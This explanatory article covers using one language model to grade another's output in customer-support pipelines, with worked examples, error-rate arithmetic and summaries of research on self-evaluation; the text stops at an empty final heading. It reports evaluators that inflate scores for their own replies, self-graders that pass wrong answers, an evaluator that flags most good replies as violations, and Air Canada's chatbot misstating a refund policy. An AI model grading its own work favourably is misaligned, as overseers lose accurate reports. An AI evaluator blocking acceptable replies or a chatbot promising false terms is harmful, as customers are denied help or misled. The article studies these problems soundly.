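# Using separate models to generate and evaluate outputs in production LLM pipelines, and when self-evaluation is acceptable

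## Generators, evaluators and the ways they can be related

Companies use large language models (LLMs) to answer customers, summarise documents and write code, often in volumes too large for staff to read. To check the quality of this output, many companies make a second model call that only grades what the first call wrote, a technique called LLM-as-a-judge. The model that writes the output is the generator, and the model that grades it is the evaluator, which many papers call a judge, an autograder or an autorater.

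The generator and the evaluator can be the same model, which is called self-evaluation. This is the easy choice because a company already has an account with the generator's developer, and adding a new provider can take real effort in some organisations, according to hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on a course for engineers and product managers.

An online shop might use GPT-4 both to run its support assistant and to grade the assistant's replies. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models superseded it long ago, but it was once a usual choice for both jobs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common reliance on it for writing training data and for evaluating the models trained on that data. The practice continues with newer models. hamel.dev, whose example evaluators include the current GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, still says that readers can use the application's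 own model as the judge.

### From a logged message to a verdict

Older support bots needed no evaluator of this kind. DoorDash, the delivery company, used to build its support flows as decision trees, so an engineer could change one node and trace the branch to see the effect. An LLM can word its answer differently each time, and many different answers may be acceptable. Somebody or something has to read them. In the shop's case the process runs like this:

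1. The shop logs an input. A customer writes that a kettle bought 40 days ago has stopped working and asks for the money back. The full record, or trace, also holds earlier messages, any documents the system looked up and any actions it took.
2. GPT-4 receives the message together with the shop's policy, which allows refunds for 30 days after purchase and free replacement of faulty goods for a year. It writes a reply that apologises, promises a full refund and says the money will arrive within five days.
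3. A program assembles the evaluator's prompt from the customer's message, the reply, the policy, the criterion to apply and the form the answer should take. Without the policy, the evaluator would have nothing to check the promise against. Too much material can also hurt, so hamel.dev recommends including only the parts of the trace that bear on the failure in question.
4. The evaluator returns a verdict, such as "fail", often with a sentence or two of explanation.
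5. Software or a person acts on the verdict.

Some checks don't need a model. In a refund example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, ordinary code confirms that the ticket is closed, the refund went through and the amount stayed under a limit. An LLM judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up, since code cannot easily test these things. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* adds human review for unusual cases and for calibrating the automated checks.

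### Comparing, blocking and monitoring

Teams use the verdicts in different ways at the last step. Before a release, a team can use them to compare a new version of the assistant with the current one. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, does this. LLM evaluators calibrated against human judgments score each candidate version on real or simulated conversations. Only versions that match or beat the current one go on to an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version while others keep the old one. The test measures customer satisfaction and the share of cases resolved without a human agent.

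*CARE* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for customer-service agents. It grades candidates before the live trial because they all face the same fixed simulation test, which makes their failure rates comparable, whereas rates from live traffic are not. The evaluator also checks every decision in a conversation, because a conversation can reach the right outcome and still contain a bad reply.

A check that can block a reply runs while the user waits. In 2024 DoorDash's support chatbot for delivery workers put each reply through a guardrail, a check it had to pass before anyone saw it. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheap first comparison with the company's help articles, followed by an LLM check of only the replies that failed it. DoorDash added the first check because a more elaborate guardrail had proved too slow and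 too expensive. Human agents served as the fallback. The company reported 90% fewer hallucinations (statements without support in the articles) and 99% fewer potentially severe compliance problems. These figures cover the whole guardrail and don't measure the LLM's contribution separately. hamel.dev likewise recommends fast, simple rules for most blocking and slower LLM grading afterwards.

In monitoring, the evaluator grades a sample of past conversations, and the operator watches the failure rate. Jia and colleagues tracked five aspects of quality this way, including the response's accuracy and its relevance to the request, using simple rules and prompts to a more sophisticated LLM. A human team also read random transcripts to check the automated grades. The same evaluator can be used for blocking or monitoring. LiteLLM, which routes calls to models, has an *llm as a judge* feature that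 lets any chat model do the grading, with a setting that determines whether a low score stops the reply or is only logged.

The effect of a mistaken "pass" depends on how the shop uses the evaluator. If the shop is blocking replies, the false refund promise reaches the customer. If it is monitoring, the assistant looks more reliable than it is. Mistaken passes do less harm when the shop is comparing two versions before release, because an evaluator that is equally lenient towards both may still rank them correctly. This no longer holds if only one of the versions runs on the same model as the evaluator.

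### One reply graded in three formats

In pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two outputs. If the alternative to the kettle reply explains that the refund period has ended and offers a free replacement, a competent evaluator will pick it. But the better reply may still not be good enough to send. Pairwise comparison is also awkward for deciding whether to block a reply, because there is normally only one reply to judge.

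Direct scoring gives a single output a number or a label. On a scale from 1 to 5, the refund promise might get a 4 for warmth and clarity or a 1 for contradicting the policy, depending on which criterion the evaluator weighs most. This ambiguity is one reason hamel.dev recommends pass or fail. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they tend to choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions.

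A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria and marks each as met or not met. For the kettle reply it might read:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the customer's problem | Met |
| Says what will happen next | Met |
| Offers only remedies the policy allows | Not met |

This reply meets two of the three criteria, but the shop would surely want to fail it for missing the last one. Someone therefore has to decide how to combine the marks. Anthropic lists the options as requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold, requiring every check to pass, or using a hybrid of the two.

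### Degrees of relatedness

"The same model" and "a different model" are too coarse a pair of categories. The relationship between evaluator and generator comes in several degrees:

| Relationship | In the support example | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | GPT-4 rates its reply at the end of the customer's chat | The model and the whole conversation |
| Same model, fresh call | GPT-4 grades the reply under a separate prompt | The model |
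| Same family | GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, grades the reply | The developer, and probably much of the design and training data |
| One trained on the other's outputs | An open model that learned from GPT-4's answers grades the reply | Habits of style and judgement picked up in training |
| Unrelated family | A Gemini or Claude model grades the reply | Perhaps some of the same public text |

A team can also combine several evaluators into a panel or use a purpose-built evaluator, a model trained specifically to grade. In either case, an evaluator may be related to the generator. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so customers often cannot confirm that models sold under different brands are unrelated.

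A model that grades its output in the same conversation can miss errors it would otherwise catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%. In code review, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were worse at telling working code from broken code when they rated it in the conversation that had produced it.

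A fresh call with a new prompt deals with that by separating the roles. One call writes as a support agent, and the other reads as an inspector, without seeing the earlier conversation. But both calls use the same model weights (the numbers that training fixed), so they share everything the model learned, including its errors. Telling the model to be strict when it evaluates doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

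The size of the gain from a fresh call is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script generated by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. The measure was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session 27.1%, a difference well within chance. Only a repeated review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. The experiment was small, was run by one author and varied widely between runs, so it is weak evidence that a fresh session makes no difference.

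Its sequel, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added other developers' models. One fresh review by Claude plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The different model evidently found errors that Claude missed. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the advantage may come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one.

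Li and colleagues indirectly measured the degrees further down the table. They trained one copy of a small model on text from GPT-4o and another on text from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had larger models choose between the two copies' answers. Their score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under the related evaluator exceeds its average win rate under both evaluators. The score was 23.6% when the evaluator had written the training text, and between 19% and 22% when the text came from a model that had learned from the evaluator's outputs. It fell to 8.9% when the evaluator was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when it was an older model from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

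By this measure, a model trained on another model's outputs is more closely related to it than a model that only shares its brand. But the figures come from 2024 models and a single pairing, and the same researchers found almost no effect when they paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3.

### Self-preference and shared errors

Two different biases can arise when the evaluator is the same model as the generator or a related one. Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. For example, GPT-4 shows self-preference if it consistently scores its own replies about the kettle above equally good replies from a human agent. Researchers began to measure this bias in 2023. Family preference is the same tendency applied to a related model's output.

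A model can repeat its own errors when grading without favouring its own output. Suppose GPT-4 misreads the policy, counts the 30 days from the day the fault appeared, and promises the refund on that basis. When a fresh call grades the reply, GPT-4 misreads the clause again and passes it. It would pass a human agent's reply with the same mistake just as readily. In principle, shared errors can therefore be distinguished from self-preference by keeping the content fixed and changing the author, which should shift the grade only if self-preference is involved.

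An evaluator from an unrelated family has no output of its own in the sample to favour, but it may well make the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give one third. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between accurate models, even from different companies, so pairing the two best models on the market may not give independent errors. Using one model's answers as the marking key for another's counted wrong answers as correct wherever the two models had made the same mistake.

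Multiple-choice tests are quite different from support replies, but the same pattern has appeared in grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLM evaluators and Jev, a general-purpose classifier from another company. Agreement between two evaluators is therefore only limited evidence that they are right. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, when models share a mistake and make it consistently, a cross-check finds no contradiction.

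### True positive and true negative rates

To see either problem in numbers, the shop needs human reference labels: verdicts by people on a sample of replies. Two rates then describe the evaluator. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. With counts from an example by hamel.dev, the comparison looks like this:

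| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find the reply acceptable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| People find the reply unacceptable | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The TPR is 95/100, or 95%, and the TNR is 8/10, or 80%. (hamel.dev counts a detected failure as the "positive", which swaps the two names.) Overall, the evaluator agrees with people on 103 of 110 replies, about 94%. That figure overstates how good the evaluator is, because one that passed every reply unread would agree on 100 of the 110, about 91%, with a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero. Self-preference and shared errors both turn deserved fails into passes, so they would show up in the bottom row, where this shop has only ten replies.

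## What can go wrong when a support assistant's model grades its own replies

Ten unacceptable replies are too few to tell one evaluator from another, so suppose the shop collects 1,000 replies, of which people judge 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable. GPT-4, which wrote the replies, grades them all, and so does a model from an unrelated family. Both pass 95% of the acceptable replies, but the unrelated model catches 80 of the unacceptable ones and GPT-4 catches only 40. These numbers are made up for illustration.

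| | Unrelated evaluator | GPT-4 grading itself |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 855 | 855 |
| Good replies failed | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong replies caught | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong replies passed | 20 | 60 |
| Reported pass rate (true rate: 90%) | 87.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-4 lets through three times as many errors as the other evaluator, even though its pass rate is more accurate, off by 1.5 percentage points rather than 2.5. This can happen because each good reply that an evaluator fails offsets a wrong reply that it passes. An evaluator that caught 55 of the wrong replies would report a pass rate of exactly 90% and still miss the other 45.

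A low TNR also makes improvements harder to detect. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes only 50 errors per 1,000 replies, while both evaluators keep the same TPR and TNR. The true pass rate rises by 5 points, but the unrelated evaluator reports a rise of 3.75 points and GPT-4 a rise of 1.75. The reported change is the true change multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.75 for the unrelated evaluator and 0.35 for GPT-4. A team that has measured both rates can correct the average, but the correction doesn't show which 60 replies were wrong.

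The same cancelling occurs with real evaluators. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested several on 200 chatbot replies, of which people had found 115 wrong and 85 correct. The chatbots served fictional companies and had to apply more than one company policy in the same reply. The last column here follows from the published counts:

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Wrong replies passed (of 115) | Good replies failed (of 85) | Pass rate (people: 42.5%) |
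|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 35 | 4 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 0 | 38 | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 19 | 19 | 42.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 passed as many replies as people did, but 19 of its 85 passes were wrong. Overall agreement with people also doesn't show how many errors a model misses. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 agreed with people almost equally often, though one missed 35 errors and the other missed none. Nine different models wrote the replies, so the table doesn't measure self-evaluation.

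An error rate of 10% is plausible for a support assistant. Liu and colleagues report that 17.4% of a sample of 1,000 replies from one company's deployed chatbots were wrong. The rate was 9.4% when a single policy applied and 29% when several did.

### A costly error can read well

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund.

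In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

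The case did not involve an evaluator, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, but it shows a kind of error that an evaluator could miss. The reply was polite and specific and linked to the right page, but it was wrong about one condition. Its style gave no sign of the mistake, so an evaluator that weighed tone and clarity heavily could give such a reply a high mark. The sum was small, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks.

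### How an evaluator comes to miss an error

A model that grades its own reply may miss an error that comes from its training. Suppose a customer asks whether descaling the kettle with vinegar voids the manufacturer's guarantee. The shop's policy doesn't cover this, so GPT-4 answers from what it learned in training and gets it wrong. A second call to GPT-4 relies on the same training, so it may approve the wrong answer. An unrelated model might catch the error, but the shop can't count on it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that models from seven families tended to make the same mistakes on the same items.

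The evaluator can also misread a policy as the generator did, even when the right policy is in its input. Policies are hard to apply when several affect one request, as when the assistant may describe a product's ingredients but may not give medical advice. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade the same 200 replies with two different inputs. It missed 85 of the 115 errors when given the company's full list of policies, and 35 when given a short statement of what that particular reply should provide and avoid. The model was the same, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the policies required. A model that misinterpreted the policies when writing a reply has to interpret them again when it grades that reply. The short statement removes this step from grading, but it can still contain a misreading if the same model writes it.

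The evaluator may also show self-preference, rating a reply highly because it resembles what the evaluator would have written. Using a different model as the evaluator removes favouritism towards GPT-4's own replies, but it helps with factual errors and misreadings only to the extent that the two models don't make the same mistakes.

### An evaluator without the policy

Sometimes the evaluator isn't given the policy. Raja (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of a support bot that politely offers 60 days for a return when the policy allows 30. An evaluator that reads only the answer can't tell that 60 is wrong. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini or Claude doesn't help, because the new model would also have to guess. With one sentence from the policy added to the prompt, even GPT-4 can simply compare the two numbers.

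In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect that Raja's example illustrates. They gave three evaluators, which differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, the same outputs with and without the source material. On claims that people had checked against documents, the evaluators' balanced accuracy (the mean of the TPR and the TNR, for which guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst evaluator with the document therefore did far better than the best one without it. On a separate set of answers from retrieval systems, which look up passages and answer from them, the most capable evaluator had an F1 of 0.217 without the passages, while a mid-tier evaluator had an F1 of 0.336 with them.

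One of those answers shows why capability didn't help. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't give enough information to say. An evaluator that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The answer sounds careful, and it would have been right if the information were missing. Once the evaluator had the passages, it pointed to one with a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

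The evaluator can work from a short excerpt of the policy manual, provided it's the right excerpt. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to catch 98% of the errors found with the full text. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. If a shop's assistant looks up the returns policy and retrieves last year's page, it will misstate the policy, and an evaluator given the same page will confirm the mistake, even if it is an unrelated model. The shop can avoid this by giving the evaluator the current policy separately from whatever the assistant retrieved.

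Missing information can do further damage if the shop sends the evaluator's criticism back to the assistant for a rewrite. On a question-answering task, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using advice from an evaluator that saw the question but not the source. The revised answers were worse than the originals.

A support evaluator may need the system's records as well as the policy, because only those records can confirm a claim such as "I have issued your refund". The evaluator in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) receives the assistant's instructions, the policies, the conversation and the logs of the software tools the assistant used. A fixed rule, rather than the evaluator itself, then determines whether the conversation passes. It passes only if the outcome is acceptable, the assistant scores at least 4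 out of 5 for following the workflow, and the assistant never claims an action that didn't happen.

By contrast, *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evaluator because it was not among the models under test, which guards against self-preference. The four criteria were human-likeness, continuity, tone and clarity, and suitability for the task. The evaluator had a reference reply for guidance, but no criterion covered whether the answer was correct under company policy.

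### Evaluators tested on customer support

Few studies compare self-evaluation with an alternative on actual support conversations. The closest, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,500 complaint scenarios built from public exchanges between customers and companies. Seven models played the support agent against a simulated customer. Four of them also scored conversations from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the outcome was fair.

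Ng and colleagues tested for self-preference by putting the four evaluators' scores on a common scale and comparing each evaluator with the average of the other three. Every evaluator exceeded that average most on its own conversations, by 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. These effects are statistically significant but modest, and all four evaluators still ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second.

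One weakness of the comparison is that its baseline is other models, not people. An evaluator that correctly scored its own replies higher than the other models did would also appear biased. In a separate check, three people scored 200 conversations. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 to 0.83, about as closely as the people's scores correlated with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can grade how an assistant handles a complaint, but little evidence that it can catch misstated refund periods, because the scenarios didn't include full company policies.

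A model that grades its own answers doesn't always favour them. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), the main evaluator, Qwen3.6-Plus, was also one of the ten models that answered questions about retail data. Two independent evaluators regraded all 16,800 answers, and the comparison showed no detectable favouritism. Where the answer was a number, a date or a name, the researchers also graded it by a fixed rule, which gave an overall accuracy of 46.8%, compared with 47.3% from the evaluator. Grading such answers probably leaves less room for favouritism than judging how well an agent treated an angry customer.

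On narrow questions, an evaluator can outperform ordinary human graders. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a test on 522 model-written summaries of support conversations. A GPT-4o evaluator and a group of human annotators each marked whether a summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised and was true to the conversation. The evaluator did better than the annotators on almost every metric when both were measured against an expert auditor's labels. This test is easier than checking policy compliance, because the conversation contains everything needed to check the summary.

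An evaluator can also be too strict. *PROBE* (2026) reports a check on an evaluator that looked for policy violations by agents that use software tools. Two of the researchers labelled the same cases by hand and found violations in 20% of them, while the evaluator flagged 77%. Over 207 cases, it raised 121 false alarms and missed only 4 violations. A shop that used such an evaluator to block replies would let very few errors through, but it would also hold back most of its good replies. Replacing a lenient self-evaluator with a different model therefore does not guarantee better grading.

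Nubank, a financial company, scores new versions of its assistant before release and requires a minimum level of agreement with humans before it trusts an evaluator. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between these scores and later business results, so the average score can be a useful guide to which version customers will prefer. But customer satisfaction is a poor way to detect errors like the Air Canada one, because a customer who has just been falsely promised a refund may well leave a good rating.

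### How many human labels an evaluator can save

The shop can have people label a random sample of replies and use those labels to remove the evaluator's bias from the average. Suppose the evaluator passes 91.5% of all replies, and on the labelled sample its pass rate is 1.5 points higher than people's. Subtracting the difference gives an estimate of 90%. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the size of the labelled sample, since the evaluator can grade as many replies as the shop likes.

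Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling an evaluator model can save. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited verdicts from the evaluator, the best method needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as human labelling alone would for the same precision. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the evaluator agrees with people no more often than the generator is right, so such an evaluator can at best halve the number of human labels.

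In the 1,000-reply example, GPT-4 agrees with people on 895 replies, or 89.5%. This is below the 90% of its replies that are acceptable, so the limit applies. Its ρ² is only about 0.14, and the shop still needs about 860 human labels, compared with 1,000 if people did all the grading. The unrelated evaluator agrees with people on 93.5% of replies, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Its ρ² is about 0.46, and the shop needs about 540 labels. The unrelated evaluator saves over three times as much labelling as GPT-4, even though its raw pass rate was further from the truth.

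The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Both people and the evaluator give yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graded scores, but only for one standard correction method.
- The corrected estimate must be unbiased, meaning right on average whatever mistakes the evaluator makes.
- People label a uniformly random sample, rather than replies chosen because they look difficult.
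- The evaluator agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the generator is right.

We can read the last condition as a statement about capability only if we also assume that judging a reply is about as hard as writing it. That is doubtful for some support errors. Comparing "60 days" with a policy clause that specifies 30 is easier than answering the customer's whole request, and Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible when evaluation is much easier than the task. Larger savings are also possible when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator, or when a strong model grades a much weaker one.

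In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was often well below half. Graded scores did slightly better, and saved more than half the labels when Llama 3.1 405B judged the smaller, related Llama 3 70B.

The limit concerns the cost of estimating an average, so an evaluator may still be useful for catching individual bad replies. But the shop cannot measure the bias once and reuse the correction indefinitely, because the bias can change with the model being assessed. When the assistant improves and the evaluator stays the same, the evaluator may count some of the new correct answers as errors. Dorner and colleagues saw this effect when they graded ten leading models against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct.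 The resulting ranking differed sharply from the true one.

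## Early experiments on models scoring their own text

When GPT-4 grades its own replies, it may favour them as well as miss their errors. The concern about favouritism dates from 2023, when researchers began using GPT-4 to rank chatbots, often including GPT-4 itself.

### Evaluators against human votes

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, put 80 questions, each with a follow-up, to six models. They then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick the better of two answers, and had language models do the same. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons it wins, excluding ties.

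| Evaluator | Win rate it gave its own answers, compared with human votes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% higher |
| Claude-v1 | 25% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | No advantage |

Zheng and colleagues wrote that they "cannot determine" whether the models are biased towards their own answers, though later papers routinely cite this work as a source for self-preference. They had little data, the differences were small, and the evaluators also favoured some models other than themselves. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

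The Claude-v1 figure is especially hard to interpret. In a separate test, the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. If Claude-v1's own answers were long, a bias toward longer answers could by itself have raised their win rate.

The same paper also gave a good reason to use GPT-4 as an evaluator. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time on the first question, while the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

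### Models that recognise their own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred.

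The scores are the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no recognition or preference. GPT-4 scored 0.672 for recognition and 0.705 for preference on XSUM, and 0.747 and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 scored close to 0.5 on both measures and both datasets, and GPT-3.5 was not far from it.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a small set of examples to pick out its own summaries. They also fine-tuned copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, to check whether training on any task would have the same effect.

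| GPT-3.5 after training on | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summaries, 500 XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Its own summaries, 500 CNN articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The longer summary, CNN articles | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |

Preference followed recognition almost exactly, even on the collection left out of training. Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether training had improved GPT-3.5's summaries, which would have justified a stronger preference for them, but evaluators slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

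The last row suggests another interpretation. Both prompts ask the model to answer "1" or "2" about the same two summaries, so a model trained to pick the longer one may keep picking it whatever the question is. Its two scores would then match even if it didn't recognize its own writing. The same could be true of a model trained to pick its own summary.

Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it. They also lacked reliable quality ratings for the summaries, so their evidence of bias is indirect. When two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 1, so on some articles each must have preferred its own, and they can't both have been right. But errors other than favouritism can also produce such a total. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) later used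 a stricter comparison and found no self-preference in GPT-4's verdicts on summaries.

### Models that favour predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that evaluators favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

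The study first measured how often each of eight evaluators agreed with the voters. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Three of the weaker models undervalued their own answers.

The 0.520 figure probably overstates GPT-4's favouritism. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and many of the 278 exceptions may have been close calls, where even a fair evaluator would probably disagree with the voters more often.

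One disagreement was over a request to list blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list immediately, while GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it couldn't see physical objects. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer was wrong, and they differed mostly in style.

To test for familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a particular model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to a token, which may be part of a word). The same probabilities can be read off for a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of N words, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

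perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the three words of a short reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability.

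Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the evaluators' choices with people's. Four of the six models tested this way favoured the lower-perplexity (more predictable) answer more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether they had written that answer themselves. The researchers concluded that self-preference may be a side effect of a preference for familiar text.

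But they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they never tested the explanation on the model with the strongest bias. They did find that several Llama models showed the same preference for predictable text when judging other models' answers. Familiarity could also lead an evaluator to favour a related model's text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for this family preference using evaluators that never score their own outputs.

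### Telling the two explanations apart

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate in ordinary use, because a model's own text is usually both recognisable and predictable. They make different predictions when an experimenter changes the name or the wording:

| Change | If the evaluator recognises the author | If the evaluator favours familiar text |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the author's name | Little change if the style still reveals the author | No change, because the words are the same |
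| Give a false author | The preference follows the stated author | No change |
| Paraphrase the evaluator's own answer | Less preference if the new wording hides the author | Less preference if the new wording is less predictable |
| Use another model's text that is equally predictable | The preference disappears | The preference remains |

Hiding model names seems to do little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every evaluator ranked its own answer higher than outside evaluators did. Revealing the models' names reduced this effect by about 8%. These results are consistent with evaluators preferring familiar text, but also with evaluators recognizing their own style.

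Models aren't very good at recognising their own text. When *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a passage, their answers were close to chance. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that results depend heavily on the format, and that models do better when they see two texts side by side. They also found that models tend to claim whichever text they think is better, which accounts for part of the apparent recognition. But most models still did somewhat better than chance when the other text came from an equally strong model.

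The same researchers repeated the fine-tuning experiment with newer models and a new final test, in which the evaluator ranked answers from many models. Training a model to recognise its own text made it rank that text higher in two of three cases. They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own, and it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. This is better evidence for recognition than the 2024 experiment, because ranking many answers is less like the training task than choosing between two, but it still shows only what a model does after special training.

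Perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared evaluators' own outputs with other models' outputs when both were highly predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the evaluators' self-preference was 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions. It was also stronger when the evaluator identified an output as its own.

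Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether rewording a model's answer changes how the model judges it. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave reasons, then compared their answers with those of other models. When the evaluator's own answer was wrong and the other was right, replacing two words of the evaluator's answer with synonyms made it choose the right answer more often. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5% and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

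Both explanations predict this result, since synonyms can make a text both harder to recognise and less predictable. The researchers then had the evaluator paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the evaluator's style. Both explanations predict that this would reduce self-preference, but it increased. With the difference in style gone, the evaluators seem to have chosen the answer whose content matched what they would generate themselves, which is closer to an error shared by the generator and evaluator than to favouritism.

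### Changing the stated author

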